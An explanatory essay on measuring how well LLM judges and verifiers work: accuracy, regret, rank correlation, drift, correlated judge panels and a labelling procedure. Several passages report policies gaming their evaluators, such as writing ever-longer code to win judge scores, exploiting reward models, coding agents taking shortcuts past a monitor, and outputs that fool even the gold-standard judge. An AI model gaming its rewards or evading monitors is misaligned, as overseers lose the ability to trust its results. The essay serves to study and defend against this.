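Suppose a model writes eight answers to one question. Experts give each answer a gold mark out of 10, and an answer needs 7 to pass. Four evaluators then mark the same answers:

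| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gold mark | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Evaluator P | 6 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Evaluator Q | 8 | 7 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Evaluator R | 7 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Evaluator S | 9 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 6 |

Accuracy is the share of pass-or-fail verdicts that match the experts', and regret is the number of gold marks lost by taking the evaluator's top answer.

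| Evaluator | Accuracy | J | Kendall's τ | Regret | Answers accepted (average gold mark) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| P | **87.5%** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 (8.0) |
| Q | 75.0% | **0.67** | 0.43 | 5 | 4 (6.5) |
| R | 75.0% | 0.33 | **0.86** | 4 | 2 (8.0) |
| S | 62.5% | 0.17 | 0.29 | **0** | 3 (6.0) |

Six of the eight answers fail, so P achieves high accuracy by accepting very few, but it rejects the best one. R orders nearly all the answers correctly, but the one it misplaces is at the top. S orders the answers poorly but still puts A first.

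A developer who wants to show a user one answer should therefore look at regret, averaged over many questions. For filtering training data, the choice depends on how many outputs are available. With thousands of spare outputs, P's strictness does little harm, and everything it accepts is good. If outputs are scarce, Q keeps both good answers but also accepts two bad ones. For pass-or-fail rewards with random errors, J determines how fast the policy learns. If the marks themselves are the rewards, the order of all the answers matters.

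None of these figures shows whether an evaluator can rank systems, because all eight answers come from one model. An evaluator that is unreliable on single outputs can still rank systems well, but only if its errors affect every system about equally. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) compared two judges with human annotators on web pages that eight models built for 671 tasks. The judges ordered 25 and 24 of the 28 pairs of models as the annotators did (τ = 0.79 and 0.71), but agreed with them on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. That would be worse than chance if there were two possible outcomes, so the comparisons presumably allowed ties. The judge with the slightly higher τ agreed with the annotators less often on individual comparisons.

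### Evaluators for coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* also tests evaluators on a harder job, judging whole software projects that models wrote from a description. The evaluator is an agent that turns the description into a checklist, inspects and runs the code, and gives an overall score. The team used 104 tasks with up to four projects each, and treated each project's score on the benchmark's own tests as approximately correct.

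| Model acting as evaluator | Picked the best project | Average regret | Kendall's τ | Average test score of projects it scored 8 or more (number) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 0.052 | 0.579 | 0.615 (139) |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 0.054 | 0.553 | 0.595 (129) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 0.080 | 0.493 | 0.610 (133) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 0.087 | 0.420 | 0.611 (118) |

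The first three measures give the same order, but in the last column DeepSeek V4 Pro overtakes Qwen 3.7 Plus. The team takes this reversal as evidence that ranking well doesn't guarantee filtering well. It is weak evidence, because a difference of 0.016 between averages over about 120 projects is probably within the noise. A safer conclusion is that large differences in ranking ability produced no visible difference in filtering.

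The evaluator's instructions mattered about as much as the model. Early versions let the evaluator pass code it had read but not run, and it sometimes fixed the project's bugs before scoring it. Fixing such problems over four versions raised the share of correct picks from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth version with even more detailed rules lowered it to 59.6%. The winner's curse applies to the 67.4% too, because it was the highest of five scores. In the later comparison of models, the same instructions, apparently with the same model, scored 62.6%.

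The team then used an evaluator for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which means generating many outputs and training only on those that score above a threshold. The starting model scored 11.4 on a test of building projects. Training on 9,139 randomly chosen outputs raised the score to 21.6, and training on the same number with evaluator scores of at least 8 raised it to 23.5. Training on all 19,050 outputs, without the evaluator, raised it to 24.8 but took more training. Filtering's 1.9-point gain is smaller than some of the swings between checkpoints. In the run on all the data, for example, the score fell from 23.1 to 21.2 and then rose to 24.8.

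When the team used reinforcement learning to train a policy to write web pages, judges that saw only the code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and the policy learned to write more and more of it. Training with a judge that also clicked through the page in a browser avoided this and led to higher test scores.

### Grading proofs

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested graders both offline and in best-of-n selection. Experts marked 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems from 0 to 7. The researchers then compared language models as graders, with and without a reference solution and a marking scheme. Four of their combinations show how average error and rank correlation can disagree:

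| Grader | Materials | Average error | Kendall's τ | Average over-marking |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 | Both | 0.96 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | Marking scheme | 1.02 | 0.54 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Both | 1.34 | 0.53 | +0.63 |
| GPT-4o | Both | 2.20 | 0.48 | +1.82 |

GPT-4o's average error is more than twice o3's, but its τ is almost as high. Much of its error is leniency, which raises most marks without changing their order much. GPT-4o is a poor choice for a developer who needs to know whether a proof deserves 6 out of 7, but it is only slightly worse than o3 at ordering proofs.

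The final grader, ProofGrader, averages several runs of a strong model with both materials and has an average error of 0.93. When it picked the best of 16 proofs, experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 marks. They gave a simple right-or-wrong grader's choices 2.48, and choosing by the experts' own marks gave 4.62. ProofGrader therefore closed 78% of the gap between the right-or-wrong grader and the experts. A right-or-wrong grader can't separate two proofs that it accepts, so finer marks probably explain part of the improvement. But the two graders also differed in other ways, such as the materials they saw, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of finer marks.

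### Does offline accuracy predict training results?

Large differences in accuracy seem to matter in training. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, while judges with at least 92% improved it. In another study, the best reward was 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter one. The first result also suggests that the judges' errors weren't random, because a judge that is 81% accurate on both correct and incorrect answers has a J of 0.62, which should have been enough for the policy to improve if the errors were random.

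Beyond such coarse differences, an evaluator's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it works as a reward. xVerify, a language model trained to check answers, is far more accurate than the rule-based checker Math-Verify, but using it as the reward instead improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. The likely reason is that rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers in an unexpected format, and policies in the same study learned to put their answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for. Training therefore removed many of Math-Verify's errors and much of xVerify's advantage.

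Reward-model benchmarks have a similar problem. RewardBench measures how often an evaluator picks the better of two prepared answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that scores answers against a checklist. It was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models but trained better policies. They also cite a reward model that withstood deliberate attacks offline but was exploited by a policy during training. A benchmark of prepared answers can't include outputs that the policy will produce only after it has adapted to the evaluator.

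### Rewards that vary enough to teach

*The Verification Horizon* argues that an evaluator used for reinforcement learning also needs to give different scores to outputs of different quality. If it gives every output a low score, it may be right that all of them are flawed, but the policy learns almost nothing about which ones are better. The paper does not test this claim separately, but it follows from GRPO, in which equal rewards produce advantages of zero.

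The size of the differences between scores matters relative to the noise. Without noise, GRPO's normalisation would undo even a tenfold shrinking of all the differences. Suppose that true quality within a group has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the evaluator's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the score rises by 1 point for each point of quality, the correlation between reward and quality is 0.89. If it rises by only 0.1 points with the same noise, the correlation falls to 0.20, and GRPO then magnifies rewards that are mostly noise.

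The scores also have to vary between outputs to the same prompt. Suppose a judge gives 8 to every answer to an easy question and 3 to every answer to a hard one. Its scores would correlate well with the gold marks across a dataset, because answers to easy questions are usually better. But all the answers in each GRPO group would get the same reward, so the model would learn nothing. A developer choosing a reward should therefore calculate rank correlation separately for each prompt and then average the results, as *The Verification Horizon* does.

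### Drift: checked on old outputs, used on new ones

An evaluator's error rates can change when a better model writes the outputs, even if the evaluator stays the same, which is called evaluator drift. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how large this effect can be. Fifteen models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and each model then judged all the solutions, including its own, without seeing a reference answer.

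Stronger models' mistakes were much harder to catch. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier correctly rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B (the true negative rate). Harder problems don't explain the drop, because the comparison included only problems that every model sometimes got wrong. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors. Strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so their wrong solutions looked sound.

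With a specificity of 0.17, J can't exceed 0.17 even if the verifier accepts every right solution. Low specificity also greatly reduces the gain from filtering. Suppose a weak model is right half the time, and the verifier has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.68. Of the solutions it accepts, 74% are right, a gain of 24 points. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the verifier accepts all its right solutions but has a specificity of 0.17, filtering raises accuracy to 91.6%, a gain of only 1.6 points. A bigger verifier may not help much. On the strongest models' solutions, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o improved results little more than Qwen2.5-7B did.

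A change in the tasks can also cause drift. Verifiers rejected more correct solutions on harder problems, often because they solved the problem themselves and got a wrong answer.

The experiment compares different models, not one model before and after training, so it doesn't show that specificity falls this far during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that gives more direct evidence, in which a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%, but there was no such trend with a strong judge.

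### Panels of judges

Some developers use a panel of judges and take a majority vote, hoping that different models will make different mistakes. How much a panel helps depends on how often its members are wrong on the same items. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges has

effective votes = k / [ 1 + (k − 1)φ ]

This is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. It follows from the same variance formula as for ensembles of reward models. Nine judges count as nine votes if φ = 0, but as only about 2.2 if φ = 0.39. At that correlation, a panel of any size counts as at most about 2.6 votes.

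Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the correct answer was taken to be the majority verdict of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

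Some of the shared errors may reflect debatable labels, since people disagree about many of these items. But the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, where the labels are less open to dispute. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Stable ways of combining the votes, such as weighting the judges by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

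Unanimous verdicts are therefore less reliable than they seem. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A developer who sends only disputed items for human review would miss these mistakes.

A panel can still be useful to a developer who has no gold labels. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on the first dataset, based on Kohli's error rates, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. A developer with labels could identify the best judge and pay for one verdict per item instead of nine.

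### A procedure for checking an evaluator

A check has to use the outputs that the evaluator will actually score:

1. The developer collects current outputs from every candidate or, during training, from the latest policy.
2. The developer draws random samples of the outputs that the evaluator accepted and of those it rejected, separately for each candidate.
3. People label both samples without seeing the evaluator's verdict or the candidate's name.
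4. The developer scales the counts back up to all the outputs, and calculates sensitivity and specificity for each candidate, with confidence intervals.
5. The developer calculates the measure that fits the use, such as regret for best-of-n or the quality of accepted outputs for filtering.
6. The developer repeats the check when a new model arrives, when the tasks change and at several points during training.

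The fourth step can reveal problems that a simple error count misses. Suppose an evaluator accepts 4,500 of a candidate's 5,000 outputs. People label 200 of the accepted outputs and find 12 wrong, and label 100 of the rejected ones and find 70 wrong. Scaled up to all 5,000 outputs, that means 270 wrong outputs accepted and 350 rejected. The evaluator's specificity is therefore only 56%, even though just 6% of the outputs it accepts are wrong. The uncertainty in the 12 errors alone gives a range for the specificity from about 43% to 69%, so comparing two strong candidates' error rates may take many more labels.

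Checks that need no labels can find some faults sooner. One is swapping the order of two answers to look for position bias, but a judge can pass this check and still be inaccurate. In *Becoming Experienced Judges*, Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of prompting GPT-4.1 to compare answers to questions about images. On one benchmark, the most consistent method gave the same verdict in both orders 94% of the time but was right only 68% of the time. Another method was consistent 81% of the time and right 75% of the time.

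During training, the developer should also track the policy with a second evaluator that supplies no rewards. If the training reward keeps rising while the second evaluator's score stalls or falls, the policy may be exploiting the first evaluator. *The Verification Horizon* shows why the two need to be separate. The team trained a coding agent with a monitor that penalised shortcuts such as looking up the published fix. Averaged over three benchmarks, the agent solved 60.5% of tasks without triggering the monitor, compared with 40.2% when trained without it. The share of tasks it solved while triggering the monitor was 0.6%, compared with 28.6%. But these results rely on the same monitor that was used in training, so any shortcut it missed would count as an honest success. The team reduced this risk by having another agent look for new shortcuts during training.

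A separate evaluator can also share the first one's weaknesses, as the correlations between judges from different companies suggest. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained against reasoning judges and produced outputs that also received undeservedly high scores from the stronger judge that the researchers used as the gold standard. If the developer uses the second evaluator to choose checkpoints, its scores are also subject to the winner's curse. Some of the human labels should therefore cover outputs that both evaluators score highly, where a shared error would otherwise go unnoticed.
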